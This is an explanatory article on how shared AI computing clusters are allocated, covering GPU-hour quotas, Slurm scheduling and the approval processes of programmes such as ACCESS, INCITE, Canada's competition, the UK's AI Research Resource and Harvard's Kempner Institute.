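# Allocating shared AI computing hardware: approvals, quotas and audit records

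## What is shared AI compute, and what does allocating it involve?

Shared AI compute is a pool of specialised computers that many researchers use but none of them owns. Its most expensive parts are graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that perform thousands of simple calculations at the same time. Training a neural network consists largely of such calculations. A university, a national programme or a company buys hundreds or thousands of GPUs, mounts them in servers and connects the servers with a fast network to form a cluster. Allocating compute means deciding who may use the cluster, how much of it and for how long, then configuring its software to enforce those decisions.

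Each server in a cluster is called a node. The Bristol Centre for Supercomputing (BriCS) runs Isambard-AI, a British national machine with four GPUs in each node. BriCS's *Job scheduling* lists 1,320 nodes in the machine's main section, or 5,280 GPUs. To run a program on those nodes, a researcher logs in to a separate machine, writes a short script that names the program, the number of GPUs and the maximum running time, and submits it. This submission is called a job. If other people's jobs occupy the GPUs, hers waits in a queue, and a program called the scheduler selects which job runs next and on which nodes. BriCS's *How Isambard works* explains that this differs from renting a machine from a cloud company, because a job has its nodes only while it runs. Notebook sessions in a web browser also go through the queue.

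Isambard-AI schedules jobs with Slurm, which is long established in scientific computing. AI teams more often use Kubernetes, according to ADMIN Magazine's *Mixed Workload Scheduling*. When a user looks up a waiting job, Slurm shows a short reason for the wait. The *Quick Start User Guide* from SchedMD, the company that develops Slurm, gives two typical reasons: "Resources", meaning that too few machines are free, and "Priority", meaning that a higher-priority job is ahead.

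Shared compute is usually counted in GPU-hours, where one GPU-hour is one GPU held for one hour. A request for sixteen GPUs for ten hours and a request for one GPU for 160 hours are both charged as 160 GPU-hours, but the sixteen-GPU request is much harder to fit into a busy cluster.

### Why training jobs hold many GPUs for days

Training a model means repeatedly running it on data and adjusting its internal numbers after each step. *Reducing Fragmentation and Starvation in GPU Clusters through Dynamic Multi-Objective Scheduling* (Mamirov, 2025) describes the main ways to spread this work across GPUs. In data parallelism, every GPU holds a full copy of the model and processes a different batch of data. The GPUs then combine their results and apply the same update to every copy. If the model is too big for one GPU's memory, engineers split it across several GPUs, which pass intermediate results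 to one another throughout each step.

A job written for sixteen GPUs cannot start with fifteen and add the last one later. The scheduler has to assign all sixteen at once and keep them assigned until the job ends, which is called gang scheduling. Because the job needs all its GPUs throughout, hardware faults are also disruptive. *MoFa* (2025), a study of training performance, notes that a single failed GPU can halt the entire job. It cites figures from Meta, which had 419 unexpected failures in 54 days while training its largest Llama 3 model on 16,384 GPUs.

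Training runs are long because they require an enormous amount of arithmetic. *Gaperon* (2025) trained the 8-billion-parameter model in its French and English family on 256 GPUs for 27 days, or 164,000 GPU-hours. *Apertus* (2025) used around 6 million GPU-hours for the main run of its largest model, which has 70 billion parameters.

Operators rarely let one job run for a month. BriCS stops ordinary jobs on Isambard-AI after 24 hours, partly to give other users a turn and partly to let its staff install security patches. Longer training runs therefore rely on checkpoints, which are saved copies of the model's state that a new job can resume from. A 27-day run needs at least 27 consecutive jobs, each of which has to go through the queue.

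### One request from start to finish

Suppose a doctoral student wants to train four versions of a small language model. From her tests, she estimates that each version needs 16 GPUs for three days, or 1,152 GPU-hours, so all four need 4,608. She adds 392 for debugging and requests 5,000 GPU-hours.

UKRI, the UK's national research funder, offers newcomers up to 10,000 GPU-hours to use within three months through its funding call *Isambard-AI and Zenith AIRR supercomputers*.

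Her supervisor is the principal investigator (PI), the researcher who leads the project and is responsible for its computing time. The PI endorses the request, which then goes to a reviewer. The reviewer considers whether the research is worth the computing time, whether the student's calculations are correct, and whether her program can keep 16 GPUs busy, then approves 5,000 GPU-hours over three months. Nothing on the cluster has changed yet, so no GPUs are assigned to the student and she still cannot run anything.

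An administrator now turns the approval into numbers that the software can check. Isambard-AI keeps its accounts in node hours, and since a node has four GPUs, 5,000 GPU-hours go in as 1,250 node hours. The administrator also limits the project to 32 GPUs at any one time. (The Slurm settings that do this come later.)

The student submits her first job, for 16 GPUs and 24 hours. The software checks that she belongs to the project, that 16 is within the limit of 32, and that the balance covers the 384 GPU-hours the job could use. All three checks pass, and the job enters the queue. Some hours later, four whole nodes become free and the scheduler starts the job on them. It finishes after 20 hours. BriCS's *Accounting* bases the charge on what a job held, so 320 GPU-hours are deducted from the project's balance, leaving 4,680.

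### Entitlement, admission and placement

After the student applies, three decisions must be made before her program runs. Entitlement is who was promised what, which people decide, usually for months at a time. Admission is whether a particular job may start, which software decides by checking the job against quota and policy. Placement is which machines the job will use. Slurm handles both admission and placement, so users easily confuse the two, but a job can fail at either one, and the remedies differ.

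Suppose the student has 300 GPU-hours left and submits another 24-hour job on 16 GPUs. Her award is valid, but the job could use 384 GPU-hours, and Isambard-AI does not start a job unless the balance covers all the time it requests. If she cuts the request to 18 hours, the job needs only 288 GPU-hours and passes the check. Now suppose she has an ample balance and 16 GPUs are free, but they are spread across 16 nodes and her program needs four complete nodes. The job passes every quota check and still waits. Doubling her award would not help, because the job is waiting for a suitable set of machines.

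In Bristol, separate organisations make the first two decisions. Outside bodies award time on Isambard-AI, and BriCS sets the queue limits. BriCS's *Applying for Access* states that the centre may not grant or extend an allocation. Elsewhere, one committee or manager may do both jobs. A scheduler cannot take over the job of awarding time. According to ADMIN Magazine, software can enforce parts of a policy, but the people who run the institution have to agree on what is fair.

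### Four kinds of promise

People use "allocation" and "quota" loosely, and four quite different promises can hide behind the words.

| Promise | Example | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Award of GPU-hours | 5,000 GPU-hours over three months | When GPUs will be free |
| Cap on GPUs held at once | No more than 32 GPUs | Whether any are free, and total use over time |
| Guaranteed minimum | 8 GPUs whenever the team has work for them | How much more the team may use |
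| Fair-share proportion | 5% of the cluster, averaged over time | How many GPUs the team gets on a given day |

The student's project has the first two. The cap limits how many GPUs she can use at once, and the award limits her total GPU-hours. If she ran 32 GPUs, her cap, without a break, she would use up her 5,000 GPU-hours in six and a half days. Spread evenly over 90 days, the award would keep an average of 2.3 GPUs running. If only the cap applied, she could use 69,120 GPU-hours in those 90 days.

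A guaranteed minimum number of GPUs for a team is the hardest promise to keep, because the operator must either leave GPUs idle in case the team wants them, or lend them out and stop the borrower's job when the team needs them back. Stopping a running job to make room for one with a stronger claim is called preemption.

Fair share is the hardest method for newcomers to understand. On Canada's national clusters, a GPU award is a target for a group's average use, according to the Digital Research Alliance of Canada's *Allocations and compute scheduling*. The scheduler compares each group's use with its target, giving most weight to recent weeks, and moves groups below target up the queue. A group above its target can still submit jobs, which run if demand is low enough, but its next jobs may have lower priority for a time. SHARCNET's *What exactly is a Resource Allocation Competition (RAC)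 Compute Award?* (2025) contrasts this with disk space on the same clusters, where an award of 100 terabytes sets a quota of that size.

The same award can be a hard limit in one country and a soft one in another. A project on Isambard-AI that has used up its hours cannot start new jobs, although BriCS lets running jobs finish even if the balance goes negative. In New Zealand, a project that has used up its allocation keeps running at lower priority until the allocation expires, according to *What Is an Allocation?* from NeSI, the country's research computing service.

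The amount of computing in a GPU-hour depends on the GPU, so an award in GPU-hours means little unless one knows which model it refers to. Canada and New Zealand both weight their accounts by GPU model. In Canada, an hour on an H100, a much faster chip than the older A100, counts about three times as much as an hour on an A100 with 40 gigabytes of memory. In New Zealand, an H100 hour counts 4.5 times as much as an A100 hour.

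### Occupancy and utilisation

A job can hold a GPU without using it much. Suppose the student opens a session on one GPU at nine in the morning, spends most of the day editing code, runs the GPU at full capacity for two hours, and closes the session at seven in the evening. Her job held the GPU for all ten hours, so its occupancy was 100%, but its utilisation was only 20%. The project is charged for ten GPU-hours, and nobody else could use the GPU during the eight hours it was idle.

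If nine GPUs in a cluster of ten are held in this way, occupancy is 90%, but the cluster is doing only 18% of the computing it could do. A manager who looks only at occupancy may think the cluster is nearly full and decide to buy more hardware.

Jobs on real clusters can leave much of their assigned GPU capacity unused. The monitoring study *Plenty of Room in the Middle* (2026) found that half of the jobs it observed used less than 5% of the GPU's processing units on average, and that more than 70% used less than a fifth of the GPU's memory. These figures count a five-minute test the same as a week of training, so they don't show that half the cluster's capacity was wasted. Low utilisation is not always the user's fault, since a program may be waiting for data or for another GPU. But the gap between assigned and used capacity matters to anyone who judges a cluster by how full it is. *Ineffective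 Occupancy in Heterogeneous GPU Clusters* (2026) warns that assigning more of a cluster's GPUs does not necessarily produce more useful work. Unused capacity also takes energy. *The Energy Cost of Execution-Idle in GPU Clusters* (2026) examined an academic cluster where GPUs kept drawing power while they sat idle inside running jobs.

Operators generally charge for the resources a job holds, not just those it uses. The Digital Research Alliance of Canada ranks groups by the resources their jobs kept from others, including any the jobs left unused. On Isambard-AI, a job that takes two of a node's four GPUs but all of its processor cores is charged for the whole node, because nobody else can use the other two GPUs.

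### Why sharing needs rules

Most of these rules are needed because there are usually more jobs than the hardware can run at once. In its annual competition, the Digital Research Alliance of Canada (2025) received requests for more than twice the GPU capacity it had. In Britain the shortage is more recent. Salmon (2026), in *The AI Research Resource and the UK's compute needs*, reports that a government-commissioned evaluation found that Isambard-AI and its sister machine in Cambridge met demand in their first phase but are now beginning to reach the limits of their capacity.

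Salmon also reports a forecast by the consultancy Technopolis that British demand for AI computing will rise roughly thirtyfold, from 33 to 40 billion H100-hours a year now to 1.1 trillion by 2031. The forecast is better evidence that demand is growing fast than of how large it is, because the absolute numbers look doubtful. Thirty-three billion hours a year would keep about 3.8 million H100s running day and night, while the main section of Isambard-AI can supply some 46 million GPU-hours a year. Yet Technopolis also estimates that national programmes meet around 15% of current demand, which is very hard to reconcile with the forecast unless that share counts users instead of hours.

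Part of the stated demand is also padding. The Canadian organisation says that most applicants ask for more GPU time than they need and then underuse it. It attributes this to the difficulty of estimating, which is surely one cause, but applicants who expect a cut also have a reason to ask for too much. Users have a similar incentive to hold on to GPUs they aren't using. A student who closes an idle session may wait half a day to get the GPU back. If she keeps it open, she loses only some hours from her balance, while the people behind her in the queue wait longer. BriCS has a small pool of nodes for this kind of interactive work, where it charges 50% more per hour, ends sessions after eight hours and limits each user to one session at a time.

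Projects can also hoard hours. Any time left over at the end of a project on Isambard-AI is lost, so a group that has saved its award has a strong incentive to use it in the final weeks. BriCS warns that if several groups do this at once, queues will grow and many of their jobs will probably never start. Some awards therefore require the project to use a minimum amount each month or quarter.

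## How do national programmes decide who gets GPU time?

Most national programmes use merit review, in which researchers explain what they want to compute and reviewers judge whether the work is worth the computing time. The American programme ACCESS is a useful example because its rules cover every step from a short first request to an appeal. The National Science Foundation (NSF), which pays for much of US academic science, funds it. ACCESS awards time on machines that other institutions operate, so an applicant deals first with the programme and then with the operator of a particular machine.

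### The four ACCESS tiers

ACCESS sorts projects into four tiers by how much computing they need, and asks for more paperwork as the amount grows.

| Tier | Typical use | What the applicant writes | Review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explore | Trying out machines, small classes, thesis work | An abstract | At any time, usually within two weeks |
| Discover | Modest research projects | One page | At any time, usually within two weeks |
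| Accelerate | Larger projects with well-defined plans | Three to five pages | By members of the review committee, usually within two weeks |
| Maximize | Anything bigger | A full proposal | By the whole committee, twice a year |

The student who wanted 5,000 GPU-hours could apply to Explore with only an abstract. If she needed more than Explore allowed, she could apply to move her project to a larger tier. She would then start with half of that tier's limit, minus what she had already used.

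The same four criteria apply in every tier, though reviewers examine larger requests more closely. They ask whether the methods suit the research question, and whether the planned computation is necessary and sufficient to answer it. They also ask whether the applicant will use suitable machines efficiently, and whether the request fits the grants that fund the project. If a funder has reviewed the science for one of those grants, ACCESS doesn't review it again. Researchers without a grant can also apply, but reviewers then assess the science themselves.

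A principal investigator (PI) can generally run one project for each merit-reviewed grant, while a PI with no funding has to put all of her research into a single project.

### Credits and the operator's veto

In the three smaller tiers, ACCESS awards credits, which the PI exchanges for time on particular machines at set rates. Each tier has a credit limit, and a new project receives up to half of it. To get the other half, the PI submits a progress report of at most three pages, describing the work so far, how the project used the machines and how it will finish. A project that stalls early never receives the second half, so an over-optimistic plan ties up less computing time.

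Credits don't entitle anyone to a specific machine. When a PI asks to exchange them for time on a machine, the operator can approve the request, change the amount or refuse. The machine may have no time available, the work may fall outside its recommended uses, or it may be unable to run the software. A researcher can therefore pass review and still have no GPUs. She can try another machine, or ask to transfer any time she already has on one machine to another. She can't pass credits to a different project.

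ACCESS can approve small projects quickly partly because nobody has to work out in advance whether a particular machine has room for them. The operator checks that when the PI exchanges the credits.

### How the largest requests are judged and cut

ACCESS sets no upper limit on Maximize requests, although individual operators may. It convenes a panel of volunteer experts from universities, laboratories and companies twice a year, and members serve for about three years. Reviewers in the relevant field read each request, then the full panel discusses it and recommends an amount. The panel can also recommend an award from a smaller tier.

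The reviewers judge merit without considering how much computing time is available. If the amounts they recommend add up to far more than the machines can deliver, ACCESS staff and the operators then apply a formula that reduces the awards until the total fits. This step, which ACCESS calls reconciliation, cuts large awards more than small ones and gives priority to projects with NSF grants.

Here is an invented example. A machine has 600,000 GPU-hours to award, and the panel has recommended 1,000,000 for four projects. The simplest solution is to give every project 60% of its recommended amount. Suppose instead that each project keeps its first 50,000 GPU-hours in full and gets half of anything above that. (The numbers and the formula are made up, and the example ignores the priority for NSF grants.)

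| Project | Panel recommends | Equal cut | Larger cut for larger awards | Share kept under the larger cut |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 600,000 | 360,000 | 325,000 | 54% |
| B | 250,000 | 150,000 | 150,000 | 60% |
| C | 100,000 | 60,000 | 75,000 | 75% |
| D | 50,000 | 30,000 | 50,000 | 100% |
| Total | 1,000,000 | 600,000 | 600,000 | 60% |

Project A gets 35,000 fewer GPU-hours than it would under the equal cut, which is enough to spare project D any cut and give project C a quarter more.

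A formula like this rewards people for splitting their requests. If project A applied as four projects of 150,000 each, the same method would give them a total of about 354,000 GPU-hours, 29,000 more than A gets as one project. ACCESS makes this harder by limiting each grant to one project, and it also tells close collaborators to submit one joint request.

Keeping supply out of the review also lets NSF see how much computing the panel's experts thought was justified in total, which is a better measure of the shortage than the amount applicants requested.

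### Conflicts of interest, appeals and unused time

Many of the people qualified to review these requests also use the machines, and ACCESS allows the leaders of its own projects to sit on the committee. A member who leads a Maximize request, or a grant that supports one, must miss the entire meeting at which the panel discusses that request. For other conflicts, the member leaves the room and cannot see the request or its reviews. These conflicts include requests from the member's own institution, from a thesis adviser or student of the past ten years, and from anyone the member has worked with on research in the past four years. Applicants can also name people who should not review their requests.

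A PI who disagrees with the committee has four weeks to appeal. The appeal can supply information that the reviewers asked for, or argue that they were wrong to reduce an award. A PI can't appeal a rejection, but can revise the request and submit it in the next round. Where possible, the original reviewers consider the appeal, and at least one of them has to support it before ACCESS will consider an increase. If reconciliation caused the cut, the appeal may have to wait up to half a year for the committee's next meeting. That makes sense, because the reviewers' judgement didn't cause the cut and the machine's time has already gone to other projects.

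When an award ends, the project loses whatever it has not used. A PI can ask for more time, but the operator may reduce a large leftover balance before agreeing. In the Maximize tier, a project that leaves a lot unused may also get less the next time it applies. (How people behave as an expiry date approaches is a matter for a later section.)

### INCITE and the NAIRR Pilot

The US Department of Energy runs a separate competition, INCITE, for its largest supercomputers. INCITE awards 60% of the available time on Frontier, at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, and on Aurora and Polaris, at Argonne National Laboratory. Researchers anywhere in the world can apply. According to the Oak Ridge Leadership Computing Facility, applicants requested more than 141 million node-hours in 143 proposals for 2026, and 75 projects won awards.

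The average proposal therefore asked for about a million node-hours. One project received exactly one million to build AI models for materials science on Aurora. Each Aurora node has six GPUs, so the award equals 6 million GPU-hours. At this scale, INCITE can review proposals slowly and carefully. Panels of international experts, one for each discipline, assess them over four months, while staff at each facility check whether the projects are technically ready to run.

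AI researchers in the United States can also use the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR) Pilot, which NSF began in January 2024. ACCESS takes requests from any field, but the pilot is specifically for AI research and teaching. It combines government-funded machines with computing that technology companies contribute. In *The National Science Foundation is building out the government’s AI research infrastructure*, Kelley (2026) reported in September that NSF was setting up the NAIRR Operations Center to widen researchers' access to computing power and other resources for developing AI. The centre is meant to turn the pilot into a lasting service.

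### Canada shares out the shortage

Canada holds one large competition a year. The Digital Research Alliance of Canada measures GPU awards in reference GPU units (RGUs), a weighted unit in which an H100 counts as about 12. In the 2025 competition, researchers asked for 43,862 RGU-years and received 13,673, or 31%.

A year earlier they had received only 21%. The Alliance then tripled its GPU capacity, but requests nearly doubled, and the new demand took up much of the added hardware.

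Each new application gets two reviews. More than 100 volunteer academics, divided into ten committees by subject, score the science. Technical staff check that the applicant has chosen the right machine, that the software will run on it, and that the amount of time requested is reasonable. Fast-track projects get only the technical review.

The Alliance then scales the requests down. For ordinary processors (CPUs), the reduction depends on the application's score and size, and in 2025 any application that scored below 2.1 out of 5 got nothing. The average score was 3.9, so this cut-off probably affected few people. For GPUs, the Alliance considers the score, the technical case, evidence that the group has used GPUs before, the research area and the size of the group, so two applications with the same score can receive quite different shares of what they asked for.

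Researchers can use more GPU time than an award of 31% gives them, because the Alliance gave out only 70% of its GPU capacity through the competition and anyone with an account can use idle GPUs without an award. Many groups without an award use as much as the smallest award provides, which is 25 RGU-years, or about two H100s running all year. A group with a small award can also keep computing after passing its fair-share target, whereas an ACCESS project has to stop when its time runs out.

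The Alliance's stated principle is that all applicants should share the burden of scarcity. This suits research that a group can scale down, such as by running 30 experiments instead of 100, much better than it suits a single long training run, because a third of a run may be useless.

### The UK lets applicants review each other

Britain's programme, the AI Research Resource (AIRR), began with two machines, Isambard-AI in Bristol and Dawn in Cambridge. *AI Research Resource*, the government's page for the programme, now lists Isambard-AI and a newer Cambridge machine, Zenith. Access has been available through several routes, which the government sets out in *AIRR advanced supercomputers for the UK* (2026) and in UKRI's *AI open access call* (2026).

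| Route | Meant for | GPU-hours | Time to use them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gateway | First-time users, and tests before a larger application | Up to 10,000 | 3 months |
| Rapid Access | Small and medium-sized companies developing AI products | Up to 20,000 | 3 months |
| Innovator (closed January 2026) | Larger research projects | 50,000 to 150,000 | 6 months |
| Open access (closed July 2026) | Projects in priority fields such as fusion energy and medical research | 50,000 to 1.4 million | 6 or 12 months |

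These limits leave a gap for mid-sized university requests. A request for 30,000 GPU-hours would have been too large for Gateway and too small for Innovator or the open-access call, and Rapid Access is only for companies. A group that needed that much would have been tempted to ask for 50,000.

Gateway has the simplest review. One member of a joint team from UKRI and the government checks that the project is in scope, that access to AIRR would add something to it, and that its compliance information raises no concerns. The team aims to review applications monthly, and UKRI (2025) promises access within two months of submission. Extensions are harder to get than in the American system because UKRI allows them only in exceptional circumstances.

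Innovator was designed as the next step up from Gateway (UKRI, 2025). StartupMag reports that UKRI expected applicants to have used AIRR before. A team that had not would spend its first month on trial and get the rest of its hours only after showing that it could use the machine at scale, for example by using at least 10,000 GPU-hours. Using that many in a month requires running about 14 GPUs continuously.

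For the open-access call, UKRI used distributed peer review, in which each applicant agreed to review up to five other proposals. *Distributed peer review applicant and reviewer guidance* (2026) gives reviewers three to four weeks to rate each proposal from one to five stars and recommends at least 250 words of comments. Reviewers may not use generative AI to write the comments. UKRI rejects the application of anyone who misses the review deadline.

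Applicants who review each other's proposals might mark down their rivals. To prevent this, UKRI divides them into pools so that nobody reviews a proposal from their own pool, a rule that UKRI's *AIRR access* (2025) had already set out for Innovator. In the open-access call, each pool also had its own share of the GPU-hours, so giving a proposal a low score may help others in that proposal's pool but doesn't improve the reviewer's own chances. Reviewers also gain nothing by reviewing well, so UKRI relies on penalties and can reject the application of a reviewer who gives consistently poor or unsupported scores.

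After the reviews, UKRI sorts the proposals into three tiers. Top-tier proposals get time first. Middle-tier proposals enter a partial lottery, which continues until the pool's hours run out. UKRI can also use a lottery in the top tier if necessary. Officials from UKRI and the government make the final decision.

The lottery addresses a weakness of scoring. When each proposal gets five reviews or fewer, the difference between an average of 3.6 stars and one of 3.8 may come down to which reviewers were strict. A draw among the middling proposals avoids ranking them on such small differences, and it also stops a panel from favouring familiar names when the scores are close. But it leaves some good projects with nothing, where Canada would have given them a reduced share.

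The call offered about 8 million GPU-hours, roughly a sixth of what the main section of Isambard-AI can supply in a year. That was enough for six projects at the maximum size or 160 at the minimum.

Companies face an extra condition because free computing time from the state counts as a subsidy. In the open-access call, AIRR time could make up at most 70% of a small company's project costs for "industrial research", or 45% for work closer to a finished product, and the company had to pay the rest. ACCESS instead requires companies to publish their results openly.

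### What the evaluation of the UK resource found

The British government hired the consultancy London Economics to evaluate AIRR. The contract was worth £265,224, according to BidStats' *Monitoring and Evaluation of the AI Research Resource*. The evaluators were to assess whether the programme had improved public access to computing and whether this had led to more science, a more skilled workforce, wider use of AI and safer AI. They were also to find out what had gone well and badly in setting the programme up.

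London Economics' first report on AIRR, published in 2026, covers the set-up and early use of the two original machines and draws partly on a user survey. Salmon reports that London Economics called the speed and efficiency of the set-up "remarkable" by the standards of government infrastructure. Universities were the heaviest users, with 414 projects from 43 institutions. The vast majority of users surveyed said that the benefits of AIRR outweighed the time and resources they had spent getting access. Around two fifths said that AIRR had led to new innovations, products or services.

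The findings on access are encouraging, but they come from people who were given access. Researchers whom UKRI turned down, or who gave up halfway through the form, would probably answer the question about time and effort differently. The two-fifths figure is also hard to interpret, because users were judging their own work and some might have found computing time elsewhere. Testing whether the reviewers chose well would require comparing projects that narrowly won time with projects that narrowly missed it. The partial lottery makes this comparison possible, since chance decides between proposals of similar quality.

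Because AIRR still had enough capacity in the period that London Economics studied, reviewers seldom had to choose between good projects. Capacity has since come under strain, particularly from the time AIRR gives to start-ups through Sovereign AI, a government-backed venture fund. The University of Bristol's *Stories from a sovereign AI supercomputer* counts around 1,000 projects and more than 4,000 users in Isambard-AI's first year, more than the operator expected.

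### Is merit review worth the trouble?

Taxpayers fund these machines, and merit review lets a programme explain publicly how it shares them out. ACCESS publishes each principal investigator's name and institution, the project's title and abstract, and the size of the award. The Digital Research Alliance of Canada's *RAC Annual Reports* list every successful project. ACCESS keeps its reviews confidential, so outsiders can't see why the panel preferred the projects it chose.

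Review can also stop people from wasting time on the wrong hardware. Canadian technical reviewers look for programs that run inefficiently or don't speed up with more GPUs, and they identify groups that need help. This is probably the most useful part of the process for a newcomer. It hasn't stopped researchers in Canada from inflating their requests, though, and the Digital Research Alliance of Canada advises them to use some GPUs before they apply for more. ACCESS's progress reports and Innovator's trial month for newcomers seem to me better ways to address the problem, because they replace a forecast with a record of use.

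The most visible drawback is delay. INCITE takes four months to review proposals. SHARCNET's *Press Releases* announced a deadline of 3 November 2026, and a Canadian group that missed it has to wait for the next annual competition and use idle GPUs in the meantime. But large requests don't have to take that long. UKRI closed its open-access call on 17 July 2026 and planned for the first projects to start on 24 August, just over five weeks later, even though some of them could be asking for more than a million GPU-hours.

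UKRI saved that time partly by moving the work onto applicants. In a call with 100 applicants, they can write up to 500 reviews, so no one has to recruit reviewers or convene a panel. Canada instead tried to reduce the work by raising the minimum size of a request in 2024. Applications fell from 707 to 670, then rose to 702 the following year. By the Alliance's estimate of its costs, the smallest GPU request that now qualifies is worth about C$29,000 a year. That is a modest sum to put before a national committee, and ACCESS's approach of asking for an abstract or a single page looks more sensible for requests near that minimum.

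Merit review can also favour people who have already had computing time. UKRI made previous GPU use a criterion in its open-access call. Canada considers both past GPU use and the size of the research group, and ACCESS allows researchers with more grants to have more projects. Asking about experience is reasonable because a group that has already kept 100 GPUs busy is less likely to waste the next 100. But winning time also adds to a group's past use, which can help it win more time, so a small early lead can grow.

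To measure this advantage, a programme would have to publish separate success rates for newcomers and returning users, adjusted for the quality of their proposals. Explore and Gateway make entry easier for newcomers by letting them build up a record with little paperwork. INCITE also reserves 10% of its time for researchers within ten years of their doctorate, and OLCF reports that 14 of the 75 projects for 2026 came through this track. If those 14 projects received exactly that 10%, each got on average about half as much time as one of the others.

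## How do universities and companies divide their own clusters?

A university or an AI company mostly knows the people who want its GPUs and expects them to want GPUs again next year. It can therefore give each group a standing share of the cluster, whereas a national programme has to choose between competing applicants it doesn't know. It can also ask people to make a case for extra time, or give a bigger share to those who help pay for the hardware. Harvard's Kempner Institute, which studies natural and artificial intelligence, uses all three methods on one cluster and publishes its rules.

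### Standing shares

The Kempner Cluster Committee divides the Kempner Institute's cluster by the kind of post people hold. This principle appears in the compute governance guidelines for the academic year 2025, which the institute approved in June 2024. The institute's *Governance & Fairshare* page repeats it and mentions no later edition of the guidelines. The committee can change the shares as the cluster grows.

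| Category | Share | Average number of GPUs |
|---|---|---|
| Directors, institute investigators, and associate faculty who have paid towards the cluster | 70% | 370 |
| Associate faculty who have not paid | 6% | 32 |
| Research fellows | 11% | 58 |
| Graduate student fellows | 12% | 63 |
| Undergraduates working in labs without access | 1% | 5 |

The last column is only a rough guide. It assumes 528 GPUs, the total the Kempner Institute reported in a 2026 call for proposals, and counts the older A100s and the faster H100s equally.

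The Kempner Institute's allocations at Harvard are fair-share targets, averaged over several months. Members of a lab draw on one share, while each fellow has a separate one, according to *Kempner Institute Partitions*, a guide from FASRC, the Harvard service that manages the cluster. A student who runs a huge job therefore lowers her labmates' priority in the queue.

Standing shares take almost no work to administer, since nobody writes or reviews a proposal. However, they are based on a person's position, regardless of the project. A graduate fellow with an urgent, well-tested experiment has the same claim as a fellow who is still reading papers. Fair-share scheduling reduces this problem, because the second fellow's unused time goes to whoever has work in the queue.

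The Kempner Institute (2023) relied heavily on voluntary restraint in its earlier rules, which asked anyone planning to run a job on more than a quarter of the cluster for four hours or longer to take precautions, such as checking every hour that other people could still get GPUs. The institute's current *Cluster Usage Policies* also set hard limits of 16 GPUs at once for each user, 96 for each lab and four for the undergraduate pool. People who want more can use a separate queue without these caps, but higher-priority work may interrupt their jobs. Anyone who monopolises the cluster may have jobs cancelled without notice and, in serious cases, lose access.

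Universities that share a machine can apply the same method to whole institutions. Bede is a GPU cluster that belongs to the N8, a group of eight research universities in northern England. When its funding ended in July 2026, six of the eight agreed to keep it going for another year. The University of Manchester's *More Access to GPUs for Manchester Researchers* explains that Manchester's share therefore rose from an eighth to a sixth, giving it a third more computing time on the same hardware. Manchester also benefited from the end of a separate allocation for outside users. In the United States, ten institutions share a cluster called Empire AI Alpha. Arias writes in *The Empire AI Alpha Fairshare and Performance Model* that the cluster's scheduler puts fairness between institutions ahead of first come, first served.

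Equal shares are easy to agree on, but Manchester is the largest member of Bede, so an equal share probably gives it less per researcher than a smaller university gets. At the moment this hardly matters for Bede's older V100 GPUs. Manchester's research computing staff say that too few people use them and are urging colleagues to apply. The newer Grace-Hopper nodes have more demand than they can meet, so a sixth of Bede is worth much less to a group that can only use those nodes.

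### Making a case for more

A standing share suits everyday work, but some projects need many GPUs at once for a few weeks. For these, the Kempner Institute offers special-project reservations, which set GPUs aside for one project and let it exceed the normal time limits. The project has to be new, limited in time, close to the institute's mission and too big for any other computing facility at Harvard. The cluster committee can approve a request, reduce it or move it to other dates. It doesn't have to give feedback, and its decision is final, whereas ACCESS allows at least some appeals.

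A reservation leaves less hardware for everyone else, which causes the most trouble just before major AI conference deadlines, when many groups are rushing to finish experiments. The institute may therefore pause reservations in the two weeks before a major deadline, or schedule them around it. A project that needs 30 uninterrupted days has to plan for this.

The institute's Accelerator Awards also give Harvard faculty from other departments up to 64 GPUs for up to 30 days. A project with the full award gets 46,080 GPU-hours and holds about 12% of the cluster for that month, as much as all the graduate fellows together. The written proposal is only 500 words long, but applicants must also show that their program already runs on at least a quarter of the GPUs they want, and report how much of each GPU it used. A review committee scores each application from 1 to 5 on four criteria, including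 technical readiness. In 2026, the institute announced the awards less than four weeks after the application deadline.

The test run is the best part of this process. Applicants can't easily exaggerate a measurement from 16 GPUs, and anyone who can't get the program to run on 16 would waste most of a 64-GPU reservation.

The University of Utah's Center for High Performance Computing (CHPC) uses proposals for its ordinary awards too. It divides them by size, as the University of Utah CHPC's *Allocation Policies* set out:

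| | Small request | Regular request |
|---|---|---|
| GPU-hours per quarter | Up to 300 | Up to 3,000 |
| Who decides | CHPC staff | A committee of researchers from several departments |
| When to apply | At any time | In a one-month window each quarter |
| When time becomes available | Immediately | At the start of the next quarter |

A small request needs little more than a title, an abstract, the group's funding and any publications from earlier use of the centre. It provides 300 GPU-hours, enough to run one GPU for twelve and a half days. The regular maximum of 3,000 GPU-hours keeps only about 1.4 GPUs running all quarter. Nobody can have more than that at once, and unused time doesn't carry over, so the student who wanted 5,000 GPU-hours would have to train two of her models in one quarter and two in the next. If she missed the 1 December deadline by a day, her regular award could not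 begin until April.

These are small amounts for a committee to consider, since a single reviewer in Britain's Gateway scheme can approve 10,000 GPU-hours over three months. Utah's committee also reviews large requests for time on ordinary processors, and it can approve four quarters at once, which saves applicants some work.

Missing out on an award has fairly mild consequences at the University of Utah's CHPC. Its *Allocations* page lists several older clusters where anyone can use the centre's GPUs without an award. On the newest cluster, Granite, groups without an award can run jobs only at the lowest priority, and jobs from groups with one can preempt them.

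### What $300,000 buys

Under terms that took effect in July 2025, Kempner faculty can also contribute money towards the institute's annual hardware purchase and get extra fair share in proportion. The minimum contribution is $300,000, which they can spread over three fiscal years. The institute doesn't accept machines in place of money, and it can decline contributions in a given year.

Its own example is a professor who pays 5% of the cost of 144 GPUs. The credit is 5% of their computing power:

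5% × 144 = 7.2 GPUs

If eight of the GPUs fail after the warranty has run out, her credit falls to 5% of those that remain:

5% × 136 = 6.8 GPUs

Over a year, the difference is about 3,500 GPU-hours. The credit raises her fair-share target but doesn't reserve any GPUs for her. The credit lasts as long as the hardware works, which the institute expects to be about five years.

If she had bought two four-GPU servers of her own, she would have lost half her computing power when one failed, compared with one eighteenth in the pool. She also pays less per GPU because the institute buys in bulk, and she can sometimes borrow far more than 7.2 GPUs. Other people can use the hardware she helped to buy while she writes up her results. A university therefore has good reason to reward contributions, since a professor who gets nothing in return may well spend her grant on private servers that sit idle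 for much of the year.

The minimum contribution can exclude good researchers who lack money. A theorist with a clever idea may have no large grant, and even a lab that could pay $50,000 would not qualify. The institute set the minimum so that each contribution would make a real difference to the purchase. Other universities ask for much less. According to UCR Research Computing's *Research Computing Resource Catalog*, a lab at the University of California, Riverside, pays a flat $1,000 a year for unlimited access to the campus cluster and can also buy hardware for it.

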